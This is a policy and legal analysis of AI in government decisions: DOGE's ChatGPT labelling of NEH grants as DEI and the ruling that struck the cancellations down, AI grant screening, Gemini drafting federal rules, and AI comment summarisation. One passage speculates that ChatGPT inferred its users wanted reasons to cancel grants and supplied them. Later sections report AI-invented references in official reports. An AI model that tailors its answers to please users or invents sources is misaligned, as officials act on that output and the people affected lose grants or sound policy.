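NEH staff had already rated the connection of grants awarded since January 2021 to DEI and related subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable. Fox wanted to find more grants to cancel among those staff had marked "not applicable". He gave ChatGPT the short description of each grant from a spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to be yes or no with a brief explanation, in less than 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI, and he later admitted he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term. He and Cavanaugh did not read the grant applications.

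| Project | ChatGPT's answer | Its reason, in brief |
|---|---|---|
| Exhibition at a whaling museum | Yes | The experience would be "inclusive" |
| Restoring a Dutch colonial house in Albany | Yes | It celebrates the culture of the colonial period |
| Digitising Boston Pops concerts from 1958 to 1979 | Yes | Sharing cultural heritage promotes DEI |
| Discussions about Chinese American veterans | Yes | It recognises Chinese American veterans |
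| War literature for veterans and others in West Texas | No | It focuses on veterans |

McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may have inferred that its users wanted reasons to cancel grants, and supplied them. That is possible, but the question also explains much of how ChatGPT answered. Fox asked whether each project related to DEI "at all", and almost any museum or archive has at least a loose connection to "inclusion". A better model might have given many of the same answers.

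Fox copied ChatGPT's reasons into spreadsheets and combined them with the staff ratings. In the end, 1,057 grants had a DEI label. DOGE's lists of grants to cancel had about 1,477 entries, including some 420 grants without the label. Only about 40 grants from the Biden years were kept.

It is hard to say how many grants were cancelled because of ChatGPT. McMahon found that the 1,057 grants lost their funding because of the DEI label alone. But DOGE cancelled about 97% of the grants, with or without the label, so it might have found another reason to cancel many of the 1,057. A "no" from ChatGPT also gave a grant little protection. On 1 April Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chairman, wrote to Fox that cancelling a project was not justified if the stated reason showed no DEI component. Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his advice. Model influence was high in the written reasons for cancelling particular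 grants, but probably lower in the decision to cancel nearly everything.

McDonald did not know that ChatGPT had written the reasons on the list. He also told Fox in the same email that "it's your decision". Between 1 and 3 April, DOGE sent notices ending more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. The notices carried McDonald's name, but DOGE staff had drafted them and typed in his signature. In one version, they wrote that the NEH was redirecting its money to further the president's agenda, and did not mention DEI or ChatGPT.

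### How ChatGPT's role came to light

The grantees could tell they had lost funding without knowing about ChatGPT, because each had a letter, a date and a sum they would no longer receive. Elizabeth Kadetsky, who was writing a book about a temple theft and the antiquities trade, had a $60,000 grant that she says required her to take a year's leave from her university. DOGE cancelled the grant four weeks before it was due to start.

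Such losses gave the grantees standing, the right to sue because one has suffered a concrete injury. They and several scholarly associations sued in May 2025. The court let the claims about cancelled grants go ahead but dismissed those about closed programmes, staff cuts and the effect on future funding, partly because the plaintiffs lacked standing. The American Council of Learned Societies, one of the associations, was still pursuing an appeal over closed offices and programmes after the final ruling, according to ACLS (2026).

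Even then, ChatGPT's part in the cancellations stayed hidden for months. In a preliminary ruling that July, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2025) described the notices as identical emails and temporarily blocked the cancellations, but it had no evidence about ChatGPT. The government had to hand over the record behind its decision. At first it produced 27 documents, none of which mentioned AI. In December the court ruled that this could not be the whole record, and the government then produced about 3,700 more documents, which revealed the use of ChatGPT.

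Lawyers also questioned Fox, Cavanaugh and McDonald under oath in depositions. In March 2026 the judge allowed the plaintiffs to put videos of the DOGE depositions back online because they concerned public officials acting in their official roles, according to Law360's *The Authors Guild et al v. National Endowment for the Humanities*.

The evidence exists partly by luck. The officials used the messaging app Signal, which automatically deleted some of their messages, but the spreadsheets survived. Fox had asked ChatGPT to explain its answers, so the files contained a written reason beside each grant. Scores alone would have been much weaker evidence. ChatGPT's explanations don't prove what produced its answers, but Fox defended several of them in his deposition. For example, ChatGPT had labelled as DEI a documentary about the Colfax Massacre of 1873, in which a white mob killed Black Americans.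 Fox agreed, saying the film was "focused on a singular race".

### The ruling of 7 May 2026

McMahon ruled that the cancellations were unlawful for three reasons. One was that DOGE had no authority to make them, because Congress gave the power over NEH grants to the chairperson and no law gave any of it to DOGE. DOGE would have lacked that authority even if Fox and Cavanaugh had read every application and not used ChatGPT.

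McMahon held that the cancellations also violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech. She reasoned that NEH grants support the private expression of scholars and writers, so the government may not withdraw them because it dislikes a viewpoint or associates them with a political opponent. The government's lawyers argued that it need not pay for every kind of speech. The Supreme Court has upheld funding limits, including, in 1991, restrictions on federally funded family-planning projects. But those restrictions were based on a limit that Congress had written into law, whereas Congress had told the NEH to support work that reflects the diversity of American culture. DOGE treated that diversity as a reason to cancel grants. McMahon accepted that a new administration may set lawful priorities for future grants.

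The government would have lost on the free speech claim even if ChatGPT had labelled every grant correctly. The court asked why officials had cancelled the grants, and the reason was the same for a whaling museum as for a project that really did promote DEI.

The third reason was equal protection, the constitutional rule against unjustified discrimination by the government. Before he used ChatGPT, Fox had searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "immigrants" and "gay". ChatGPT then repeatedly gave a project's focus on Black people, Jews or women as the reason for the label. McMahon compared the two projects about veterans and concluded that the difference was that one concerned Asian Americans.

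The government argued that if anyone had classified grants by viewpoint, it was ChatGPT. McMahon rejected this, writing that "ChatGPT was the Government's chosen instrument for purposes of this project". Fox had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. The government could not point to a single grant that Fox had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT's reason. Once officials adopt an AI system's classifications as part of an official act, she held, the classifications are the government's own for constitutional purposes. (The EU's Court of Justice went the other way along the chain in the SCHUFA case, and held the maker of a score responsible for a decision that a bank completed.)

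### What the ruling leaves open

The law firm Feldesman, in *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants* (2026), calls the ruling an important precedent that the use of AI does not excuse unconstitutional conduct. That reading is fair but narrow. The ruling does not require agencies to test an AI tool, disclose it or have a person check its answers. It would not forbid the NEH's chairperson from using AI to sort new applications by neutral criteria, although separate federal rules cover "high-impact" uses of AI.

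McMahon did not decide one of the plaintiffs' claims that might have led to a broader ruling. It fell under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts strike down agency decisions that are "arbitrary and capricious", for example because the agency ignored an important part of the problem. Under this claim, the court could have considered whether a 120-character answer about a short description is a sensible basis for cancelling a grant. But the plaintiffs had already won on other grounds, and recent Supreme Court orders had made it doubtful that her court could hear the claim.

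The order also does not require the government to pay anyone immediately, although the word "reinstatement" in Feldesman's title may suggest otherwise. William Goldstein, who was still waiting for the last $10,000 of a grant for a biography of the playwright Larry Kramer, might have to bring a separate case in the Court of Federal Claims, which handles contract claims against the government. The government must, however, withdraw the termination notices and tell every affected grantee about the ruling. It may not cancel the same grants again on similar grounds or use the cancellations as a basis for spending the money elsewhere.

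The day after the ruling, Collins (2026), in *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional*, reported that it was not yet clear whether the government planned to appeal. The ruling is probably weakest on which court should hear the case. In August 2025 a divided Supreme Court temporarily paused a lower court's order against cancelling medical research grants, and the justice with the deciding vote thought such disputes probably belonged in the Court of Federal Claims. McMahon considered her case different because her ruling rests on the Constitution and DOGE's lack of authority, not on the Administrative Procedure Act.

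### A foundation that screens new applications with AI

AI can also remove applications before any grants are awarded. The "la Caixa" Foundation in Barcelona does this openly in its main programme for biomedical research. *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals* (Carbonell Cortés, 2024) describes a pilot, meant to reduce the work of running the competition, in which an algorithm looks for "immature" proposals before peer review and suggests to a human overseer that the foundation remove them.

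In one round described in Nature's *When AI rejects your grant proposal*, three algorithms trained on past successful applications flagged 122 of 714 proposals as having a low chance of success. Two human reviewers looked at the flagged proposals and put 46 back into the competition. The foundation rejected the other 76 and sent the remaining 638 to specialist reviewers, and 34 of those proposals received funding.

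Recruiters typically look at the candidates that hiring software has kept, so they can't rescue anyone it has removed. The human check at "la Caixa" is in the right place, because people look at what the software has marked for removal. They also seem to take the job seriously, since they overruled the software in 38% of cases. Fox used ChatGPT in almost the opposite way, to find reasons for cancelling grants that the agency's own staff had not connected with DEI.

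The 38% is not an error rate, because the two reviewers may have rescued some hopeless proposals and rejected some good ones. To measure the errors, the foundation would have to compare the screening with the results of full peer review, and it could start with the 46 rescued proposals. About 5.3% of the proposals that went to peer review won funding, so if the algorithms' flags were unrelated to a proposal's chances, two or three of the 46 would be expected to win. One round would give too few winners to conclude much, but the foundation could combine the results of several.

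The 76 rejected proposals are harder to judge, because specialists never reviewed them. If they were as good as the rest, about four would have won grants. The real number is probably lower, since both the algorithms and the reviewers rated them as weak. Specialists could review a random sample to find out, as with rejected CVs.

With a fixed budget, such mistakes do less harm than they seem to. If a rejected proposal would have won, another one got the money, and science lost only the difference in value between the two. In return, the screening cut the number of proposals for specialist review by about 11%. The bigger worry is that algorithms trained on past winners may give low scores to good proposals that don't resemble those winners. If so, unusual ideas would lose out year after year, and the list of funded projects wouldn't show it.

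A rejected applicant would find this very hard to notice. In that round, 680 of the 714 applicants got nothing, and only 76 of those 680 were rejected at the screening stage. Unless the foundation tells them, applicants can't know whether an algorithm flagged their proposal or a specialist turned it down, and most had little reason to expect a grant.

The First Amendment also does not bind private foundations, so the NEH ruling would not help applicants challenge one. It could help them challenge a public agency, but only if somebody sued. Suppose an agency asked ChatGPT Fox's question about 1,400 new applications and rejected every one that got a "yes" before peer review. The constitutional objections would be much the same. But the applicants would receive an ordinary rejection rather than lose an existing grant, and they might never have a reason to ask for the spreadsheet.

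## AI that drafts rules and summarises evidence for governments

DOGE wanted to use AI on federal regulations as well as on grants. In July 2025 The Washington Post described a leaked DOGE presentation that proposed eliminating half of all federal regulations, partly by having AI draft the paperwork. Six months later the nonprofit news organisation ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to write rules with Google's Gemini. The department regulates aircraft, gas pipelines and freight trains carrying toxic chemicals, so a bad rule can get people killed.

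### A draft rule in twenty minutes

ProPublica based its report on department records and interviews with six employees. In December 2025 more than 100 staff attended a demonstration of Gemini. One of them recalled the presenter saying that it could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations. The presenter asked the audience for a topic, typed in some keywords and got something that looked like a Notice of Proposed Rulemaking, in which an agency sets out a planned rule and its reasons. But it seemed to lack the text of the regulation that people would have to obey.

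The 80% to 90% is one person's memory of a presenter's estimate, and nobody seems to have published a measurement behind it.

The officials' main reason was speed. Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, told a meeting in January 2026 that it shouldn't take more than 20 minutes to produce a draft rule with Gemini. He wanted rules to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days. Complex rules can now take months or years to write. According to notes of the meeting, he said the department wanted rules that were "good enough" and didn't need them to be perfect or even very good.

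Issuing rules faster can save lives. If a new brake inspection would prevent ten deaths a year, delaying it by two years means about twenty more deaths. But drafting the text is only part of the delay. Somebody also has to study the accidents, estimate the costs and find out what the law allows, and Gemini saves that time only if officials let it do that work too.

Several employees were alarmed and told ProPublica that rule-writing takes knowledge of the subject, the statutes and the case law, and that mistakes could lead to lawsuits, injuries or deaths. Mike Horton, the department's acting chief AI officer until August 2025, compared the plan to letting a high school intern write the rules. The presenter had shown little concern about invented content, expecting staff to correct it. One employee concluded that the job would be "to proofread this machine product". Fewer people are left to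 proofread, because the department's workforce of 57,000 shrank by almost 4,000 in the year after January 2025, and it lost more than 100 lawyers.

### What the department has done since

The department has kept AI in its plans for rulemaking. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Part I-AI Use Case Strategic Alignment*, its strategy for 2026 and 2027, promises "AI-assisted rulemaking" that will analyse technical data and public feedback. An AI policy that the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) dated 26 August requires a "qualified and responsible employee" to review and validate AI results used for a final action document. (The policy's effective date still reads "JULY XX, 2026".)

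Under the same policy, the department deletes prompts and AI outputs after seven days. Staff must first copy any official records into a proper filing system, so someone has to recognise them as records within the week. On Zerzan's timetable, the department could delete the prompts behind a first draft three weeks before the draft was ready for the White House. Ramzanali and Mullins (2026), in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, warn that agencies shield their decisions from oversight if they fail to create records of their use of AI.

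It is hard to tell how many rules Gemini has helped to write. A staff member told ProPublica that the department had already used AI to draft a Federal Aviation Administration rule, which was unpublished at the time, but nobody outside the department seems to have identified it. Agencies do not acknowledge using AI in specific rulemakings, according to the abstract of an article by the administrative law professor Bridget Dooling, carried in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026).

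The U.S. Department of Transportation publishes a list of its AI uses, the *DOT Consolidated Super Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026). "Super Intelligence" is the federal government's new term for AI. The department updated the list in October 2026, but the period it covers ended on 15 November 2025, a few weeks before the Gemini demonstration.

### Whether an edited draft counts as high-impact

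The main rules for federal agencies' own use of AI are in M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memo from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). Under the memo, AI is "high-impact" if its output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on, among other things, civil rights, access to jobs, or health and safety. The Biden administration's earlier memo also used the phrase "a principal basis", as the Federation of American Scientists notes.

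An agency that uses high-impact AI must test it before use, write an impact assessment, have someone who did not help develop the AI review that assessment, train the people who use it and keep monitoring the results. The agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements in writing, and small pilots are exempt. Agencies must also list each high-impact use individually in their public inventories, according to OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026).

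A safety rule easily meets the second half of the definition, because it binds companies and affects people's safety. It is harder to say whether the AI's output is a principal basis for the rule. The memo lists 15 kinds of use that OMB presumes to be high-impact, such as controlling traffic systems and judging applications for benefits. Drafting rules isn't on the list, but the list isn't exhaustive, so a drafting tool could still qualify. However, an official who decides that a use is not high-impact has to explain why in writing only if that use is on the list.

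The fullest official reading of "principal basis" comes from Scott Kupor, who heads the Office of Personnel Management, which sets federal hiring policy. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026) advises agencies to ask what actually supplied the justification for a decision. In the office's view, an AI-drafted job description is typically not a principal basis if the responsible official independently reviews, revises and adopts it. If the official adopts it without substantive, documented review, the agency should treat the use as high-impact.

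The Department of Transportation doesn't have to follow this interpretation when it writes rules, but it is sensible to try it. Suppose the department wants to set how often railways must inspect the brakes on freight trains.

| How officials use Gemini | Is its output a principal basis? | What Gemini influenced |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers choose 90 days from accident data, and Gemini writes the explanation | Probably not | The wording |
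| Gemini proposes 90 days and gives reasons, and an official improves the wording and signs | Yes | The choice and the reasons |
| Gemini proposes 60, 90 or 120 days, and engineers test all three against accident data and choose 90 | Probably not | The options |

The share of the text that Gemini writes hardly matters. Gemini may write 90% of the words in the engineers' rule without affecting the inspection interval, and an official may rewrite half the text without changing the interval Gemini proposed. An edited and signed draft can therefore meet the wording of M-25-21 if the official mostly edits, but it probably doesn't if the official works through the evidence and could defend the rule without the draft.

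The engineers who test three intervals are the hardest case. Their judgement justifies the choice of 90 days, so the use is probably not high-impact. But nobody tested 30 days, which might have prevented more accidents. The primary school's governors were in the same position when they chose from six reading courses. OMB recognises this sort of influence elsewhere in its memo, describing risks that arise even if AI "merely informs" a decision or if the people involved don't know how far it influenced them. But it requires safeguards only when AI output is a principal basis for the decision.

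An agency's procedures can also make independent review less likely. *FAR from the APA*, by James Goodwin and Arvind Salem in Notice & Comment, describes how DOGE used SweetREX, a tool built mainly on Gemini, to review more than a thousand sections of the housing department's regulations and recommend changes. Staff had to justify any disagreement with the tool in writing, which made agreeing easier. In the hiring experiment described earlier, people readily followed AI recommendations even without such a rule. On Kupor's reading, recommendations adopted this way should count as a principal basis, but the agency itself decides whether they do.

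### What White House reviewers and commenters can see

Important federal rules usually go through several checks after drafting. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, part of the Office of Management and Budget, usually reviews a significant rule before the agency proposes it and again before it becomes final. Its staff examine the costs and benefits and ask other agencies for their views, so they may well notice a missing cost or a weak argument. They see the draft and its supporting analysis, but would have to ask for the prompts given to the AI. They may also have many more drafts to read if drafting takes 20 minutes.

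The agency then publishes the proposal and invites comments, typically for 30 to 60 days. Comments can catch some errors of omission, unlike a clinical trial, which tests only the drug that a company submits. For example, a railway engineer who reads the brake proposal can ask why the department didn't consider a 30-day option. The agency must respond to significant comments before it makes the rule final.

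The proposal still gives its writer an advantage. Under US case law, a final rule has to be a "logical outgrowth" of the proposed one. The department could probably move from 90 days to 60 after reading the comments. If a commenter persuaded it to drop inspections and require sensors on every wagon, it would probably have to publish a new proposal and start again. The department therefore has a strong reason to stay close to the first draft, whether a person or an AI wrote it. Agencies can also skip public comment in some cases, such as when they have "good cause".

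People commenting on a proposed rule can also ask whether the agency used AI. In *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking*, Jordan Ascher describes how Governing for Impact, the policy group he works for, asked the Office of Personnel Management whether it had used AI on a proposed rule, what the prompts and outputs were, and how staff had checked the results. Courts have long required agencies to disclose the important data behind a proposal and explain the assumptions in any computer model they rely on. Ascher accepts that this duty may not cover every use of AI. It plausibly applies if an agency uses Gemini to estimate how many accidents a rule will prevent, but it is less clear that it applies if the agency uses Gemini to suggest which three intervals to study.

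### What a court can see

People harmed by a rule can challenge it as "arbitrary and capricious" under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). The judge then asks whether the agency considered the important parts of the problem and explained its choice.

A court has caught an omission by the Department of Transportation before. In 1981 the department's road safety agency repealed a requirement that cars have automatic restraints, which could be either airbags or automatic seat belts. The agency had concluded that manufacturers would mostly install belts that drivers could detach, so the requirement would save few lives. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court held the repeal arbitrary because the agency had not considered requiring airbags alone. The judges could see this omission without knowing who had drafted the document, because airbags were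 part of the old rule. It would have been harder for them to notice a missing option that nobody had raised, and the law doesn't require an agency to discuss every conceivable alternative.

In *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?*, Jones and Ünel conclude that the Act doesn't forbid agencies from using AI. If a rule has good evidence, answers the main comments and gives coherent reasons, they think a court is unlikely to look into how the agency used AI, unless something outside the rule suggests the agency relied on it too much. A rule with bad reasons will fail whether a person or a model wrote it. Drug regulators make much the same argument for ignoring how a company found a molecule.

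The argument is weaker for rules because a court has no trial data to show whether a rule works, and mostly has only the agency's own explanation. Writing 200 pages of reasons used to force staff to think about the problem, but Gemini can now produce the pages without that effort. Broughel (2026), in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, warns that AI may give agencies better-looking justifications instead of better decisions if their incentives stay the same. Long before AI, officials sometimes chose a policy first and found reasons for it later, but AI makes this easier to do and harder to spot.

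Courts also apply a "presumption of regularity": they assume officials did their work properly unless there is evidence that they didn't. Dooling argues that this made sense when agencies wrote their own rules, but that the use of contractors had already weakened the assumption before AI undermined it completely. Anyone who wants to challenge the use of AI must first know which rule it helped to write. The humanities grantees at least knew where to start, because they had received a cancellation notice, but they learned of ChatGPT's part only after a court found the government's first set of documents incomplete.

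Former federal officials nevertheless warn that courts may overturn rules made with AI, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report. This fits with Jones and Ünel's view that using AI is unlikely by itself to get a rule overturned, but that learning of it could sway a judge who already doubts the agency's reasons. The risk gives agencies a reason to use AI carefully, but also a reason not to disclose that they used it.

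Jones and Ünel suggest that an agency is legally safer if its AI proposes three standards, with arguments for and against each, and officials pick one. This is better than accepting a single proposal, but three options from one model may all rest on the same assumption. Officials would do better still to write down some options before they ask the AI.

### When AI also sorts the comments

Agencies sometimes get more comments on proposed rules than their staff can read, and have long paid contractors to read and summarise them. Some agencies now use AI. SEJ reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has a tool that classifies each commenter as for, against or neutral. The Department of Transportation uses AI agents to categorise comments and detect their sentiment.

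Sorting comments by sentiment is useful for counting them, but a comment period isn't a vote. Suppose 12,000 people comment on the brake proposal, and 12 of them are engineers who explain that a common type of valve sticks below −30°C, so trains in the far north need a different test. The AI correctly marks all 12 as "opposes" and files them under "safety concerns" with 5,000 others. An accuracy score would show no error, but the official who reads the summary never learns about the valve. If staff checked a random 400 comments, they would have about a one-in-three chance of reading any of the engineers' 12.

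The engineers know what they wrote, so they can see that the final rule doesn't address it, and a group with enough money can sue the agency. That makes this omission easier to discover than most, including the discarding of a drug compound, although the discovery may come after the rule has taken effect.

It is more worrying that Gemini could miss the same issue twice if it both drafts the proposal and sorts the comments. If it left cold weather out of the draft, it may also treat comments about cold weather as unimportant. Agencies could reduce this risk by using a different model for each task or having people read every technical comment in full.

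Ascher (2026), in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, proposes that an agency shouldn't use AI for a task if checking the answer takes as much work as doing the task. A lawyer can check an AI's claim that a rule complies with one court case by reading the case, but a claim that the rule complies with every relevant case is much harder to check. A summary of thousands of comments may be similarly hard to check, because the surest way to know whether it is complete is to read the comments. Ascher suggests testing the AI on old comment records that staff have already analysed, which would at least show how often it misses points they found.

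### Britain's Consult tool

The British government has published much more about Consult, its own tool for this job, which its Incubator for AI developed. Consult analyses free-text answers to public consultations. A language model reads the answers in batches and proposes themes, then merges the ones that overlap. Officials edit the list of themes, and the model assigns each answer to one or more of them. Officials can see how common each theme is and read the answers assigned to it. The incubator has published the code, so outsiders can test the method on their own data.

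The first live test of the AI was on a Scottish Government consultation about cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers, which drew more than 2,000 responses. Officials also checked every response by hand. The British government reported that the AI's results were nearly identical to the officials' and that the differences had a negligible effect on how the themes ranked. A full human check is the right way to begin, because it can reveal points the AI missed as well as answers it filed wrongly.

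In a later test, Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry. According to the government, this took about two hours and cost £240, and experts spent another 22 hours checking the results. Consult's sorting matched that of one group of experts 83% of the time, while two groups of experts matched each other 55% of the time.

These are good results for sorting, and it would be unfair to expect the software to be perfect when experts often disagree about where an answer belongs. But 22 hours for 50,000 responses is about 1.6 seconds each, so the experts can't have reread them all. Agreement on themes is also weak evidence that the list of themes was complete. A point that only a dozen people make, like the engineers' warning about the valve, may never become a theme, and an official who edits the list can't add a theme she hasn't read about.

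Consult also has a public record under Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. The record explains what the tool is for, how it works, how officials use its output and what risks its developers considered. Government policy, though not statute, requires central departments to publish such a record if a tool has a "significant influence" on a decision-making process with public effect or deals directly with the public. Significant influence on a process is a broader test than being "a principal basis" for a decision, and it suits a tool that only sorts evidence.

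The record describes the tool in general and doesn't show how it handled a particular consultation. A campaigner who thinks officials missed her point would still need to see the list of themes and how Consult classified her answer. But she knows that the tool exists and what to ask for, which is more than Dooling thinks Americans can know about most rules.

### False references in two official reports

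AI can also change the evidence before anyone proposes a rule. In May 2025 the US government's "Make America Healthy Again" commission, led by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published a report on chronic disease in children. It had more than 500 references, and a week later the news site NOTUS reported that at least seven of the studies it cited did not seem to exist. The epidemiologist Katherine Keyes, listed as an author of a cited paper on teenagers' mental health, told NOTUS she had not written it. Other researchers said the report had misdescribed their real work.

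The White House blamed "formatting issues" and posted a corrected version of the report the same day, but reporters then found more errors in it. The health department called the original mistakes minor and said the substance of the report had not changed.

AI played some part in the report, but it is unclear how large. The Washington Post found that several web addresses in the references contained a tag that OpenAI's software adds to its citations. This is strong evidence that somebody used ChatGPT or a similar OpenAI product to find sources. It doesn't show that AI wrote the text, chose the conclusions or invented each false study, although language models were well known at the time for inventing plausible references. Officials did not explain how they had compiled the references.

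In the second case, Australia's employment department paid the consulting firm Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the computer system that helps to penalise jobseekers who miss appointments or other obligations. The department published the report in July 2025. Chris Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it attributed a nonexistent book to a colleague whose work he knew. He also found other false references and an invented quotation from a court judgment.

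Deloitte's corrected version appeared in October. It removed the quotation, cut the reference list from 141 entries to 127, and disclosed for the first time that the firm had used a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o model. The use of AI is therefore better established here than in the American case, but Deloitte did not publicly say that the tool had caused the errors. The firm agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department said that the recommendations had not changed, but Rudge objected that nobody could trust recommendations built on such a method.

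The governments' defence could be right, because a sound conclusion can have a bad footnote. But an unchanged conclusion is not very reassuring. If removing false references changes none of the recommendations, either the references never supported any of them or nobody reconsidered the recommendations afterwards.

The officials who received or published the reports missed these errors. A journalist and an academic were able to find them because both documents were public and had reference lists. Anyone can look up a title or ask its supposed author, and one nonexistent book is enough to make people check the rest. A confidential briefing for a minister would not get this scrutiny. Newer models invent references less often, and software can check whether a cited paper exists, so this fault should become rarer.

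### Studies that a summary leaves out

In evidence summaries, as in the FDA's summaries of side-effect reports, omissions are harder to notice than inventions. Suppose a ministry asks an AI system for evidence on cutting a disability benefit. The system finds 20 real studies in which employment rose and misses three in which claimants became ill. A reader could check all 20 references without learning about the other three.

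Researchers have measured how often AI makes such omissions when it screens studies for systematic reviews, which aim to find all the evidence on a question, and the results vary considerably. Moghaddam and Alipour (2026), in *ARISMA*, describe a review of opioid policies in which GPT-4 left 1,738 of 43,480 articles for people to read and recommended excluding the rest. A test found no wrongly excluded articles, but the margin of error allowed for a rate of up to 5%.

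The number of relevant articles GPT-4 missed depends on what that 5% means. If up to 5% of the excluded articles were relevant, GPT-4 could have dropped about 2,100 relevant articles, more than the total it kept. If it lost at most 5% of the relevant articles, the number would be under 100. Human screeners miss studies too, especially after reading thousands of abstracts, and without the software the reviewers might have searched fewer articles. GPT-4 is also an old model now.

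AI summaries can also change the evidence by generalising too broadly. Moghaddam and Alipour cite research in which AI summaries of scientific studies were nearly five times as likely as human ones to do this. For example, if researchers found that a benefit cut raised employment among men under 30 in one city, an AI might summarise this as "benefit cuts raise employment". Someone checking the summary would have to read the study to find the error, not just confirm that the study exists.

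Moghaddam and Alipour recommend that people draw up a small set of studies that any good search must find, then test the AI's search against it. If experts on disability benefits named ten important studies and the system found only seven, the ministry would know that the search had missed important studies before the minister read the summary. The ministry could run this test without knowing how many relevant studies exist, but the test would not reveal studies that the experts had also missed.

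## What the cases share, where they differ and what could be done

AI influenced the result in every case, but the legal triggers vary widely and the later checks catch different mistakes. The table compares nine uses.

| Use of AI | What it shaped | Legal trigger | Later check | Errors the check can catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit scoring in the EU | Who got a loan | A score on which lenders draw strongly (GDPR); a listed use (AI Act) | Complaint by the applicant | Wrong refusals that someone contests |
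| Hiring in New York | Who got an interview | Software that outweighs other criteria or people's conclusions | Bias audit, recruiter's review | Unequal selection rates; weak candidates on the shortlist |
| Drug discovery | Which targets and molecules a company tested | None, unless the results support an application in Europe | Laboratory tests and trials | Toxic and useless drugs |
| Scoring of trial biopsies | Who entered a trial and who counted as improved | A company offers the scores as evidence | Regulator's review, rereading of slides | Wrong scores in either direction |
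| Research hypotheses | What scientists tested first | None | Experiments, peer review | False hypotheses |
| Safety tests of AI models | Which conversations staff read | Extensive internal use of a powerful model (California) | Staff and outside assessors | False alarms; missed dangers if someone samples the rest |
| Cancelling humanities grants | The reasons for cancelling | The Constitution and the limits of DOGE's authority | Lawsuit | Unlawful cancellations |
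| Screening grants at "la Caixa" | Which proposals specialists read | Probably none | Two reviewers read the flagged proposals | Some good proposals that the software flagged |
| Drafting US federal rules | The options and reasons in a draft | AI output that is "a principal basis" for an action | White House review, public comment, courts | Bad reasons; omissions that a commenter notices |

Most of these checks examine what the AI let through. Omissions came to light in two situations. In the first, OQ and the humanities grantees knew what they had lost and could go to court. In the second, at "la Caixa" and when pathologists reread liver biopsies, somebody had kept the rejected material and had a reason to look at it again. A drug company may also keep its discarded compounds, but nobody complains when a compound is rejected, and testing them costs money.

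Before the SCHUFA ruling, Binns and Veale (2021) pointed out in *Is That Your Final Decision?* that lawyers had paid little attention to how Article 22 of the GDPR applies to decisions made in several stages. An automated step near the start can rule out a result whatever people do later. Human involvement can also be adequate in general but absent for some people. For example, if staff read every CV that software scores above 60 and none of the others, only the rejected applicants get a fully automated decision. The problem extends beyond Europe, as Jotwell, an online journal of legal reviews, notes in its discussion of the article, because many other legal systems have bans similar to Article 22.

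### Why the rules concentrate on final decisions

The simplest explanation is that the law protects people who can point to a loss. This works well for privacy and discrimination law but badly for safety law, which often acts early if the possible harm is large. It fits OQ, New York's job applicants and the humanities grantees, and the court in the grants case dismissed some claims partly for lack of standing. But California requires AI companies to assess catastrophic risks from internal use before anyone is harmed, and the FDA examines AI evidence before a drug goes on sale. Having an identifiable person with an interest in the result isn't enough either, because that describes each of the 76 applicants whom "la Caixa" turned away at the screening stage.

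Oversight is also easier when there is one accountable decider. When 150 laboratories each switch to a protein with more data, nobody has made the decision that matters. But two cases contradict this explanation. Insilico chose its own target, and neither the FDA nor the EMA had rules for how it did so. In the grants case, McDonald's name was on letters that DOGE had written, so it was far from obvious who had decided, yet the court still ruled the cancellations unlawful.

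Ease of measurement explains what some rules require better than it explains when they apply. New York requires impact ratios because an auditor can easily count how many men and women a tool selects, while counting the good candidates it missed would take much more work. But if ease of measurement decided where rules apply, drug discovery would be among the first fields to be regulated, because a laboratory can test whether a molecule binds to a protein. The White House memo on federal AI, by contrast, covers decisions whose effects may take years to measure.

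Regulators often say they focus on the final decision because they trust later checks. Drug trials largely justify that trust when the risk is a toxic drug. But the EU's AI Act treats a CV-ranking tool as high-risk even when a recruiter reviews every shortlist, so lawmakers evidently didn't trust that check. They excluded research tools from the Act, although peer review, one of the main checks on research, is short of reviewers. Trust in a later check also doesn't justify ignoring the options an AI tool leaves out.

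The AI Act's preamble gives the freedom of science as a reason for the research exclusions, which is direct evidence of another motive. Even without those exclusions, ranking compounds would not be high-risk, because it isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. SCHUFA lost despite its trade secrets, which an authority or court can now inspect, so trade secrecy limits what outsiders can learn more than it limits which stage the law covers. Neither motive explains the case of the US Department of Transportation, which has no commercial secret to protect when it drafts a brake rule. Insilico has published much more about how it chose TNIK than the department has about its prompts.

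### Whether industry set the agenda

Companies may also have steered lawmakers towards some problems and away from others. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts on US AI policy about regulatory capture, in which industry influence produces policy that harms the public interest. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, more often than direct lobbying and other advocacy (13) or influence through academic research (10). The experts described companies shifting attention between problems and supplying the default standards and measures. The paper cites Bachrach and Baratz's 1962 essay, among other works, for the idea of agenda-setting.

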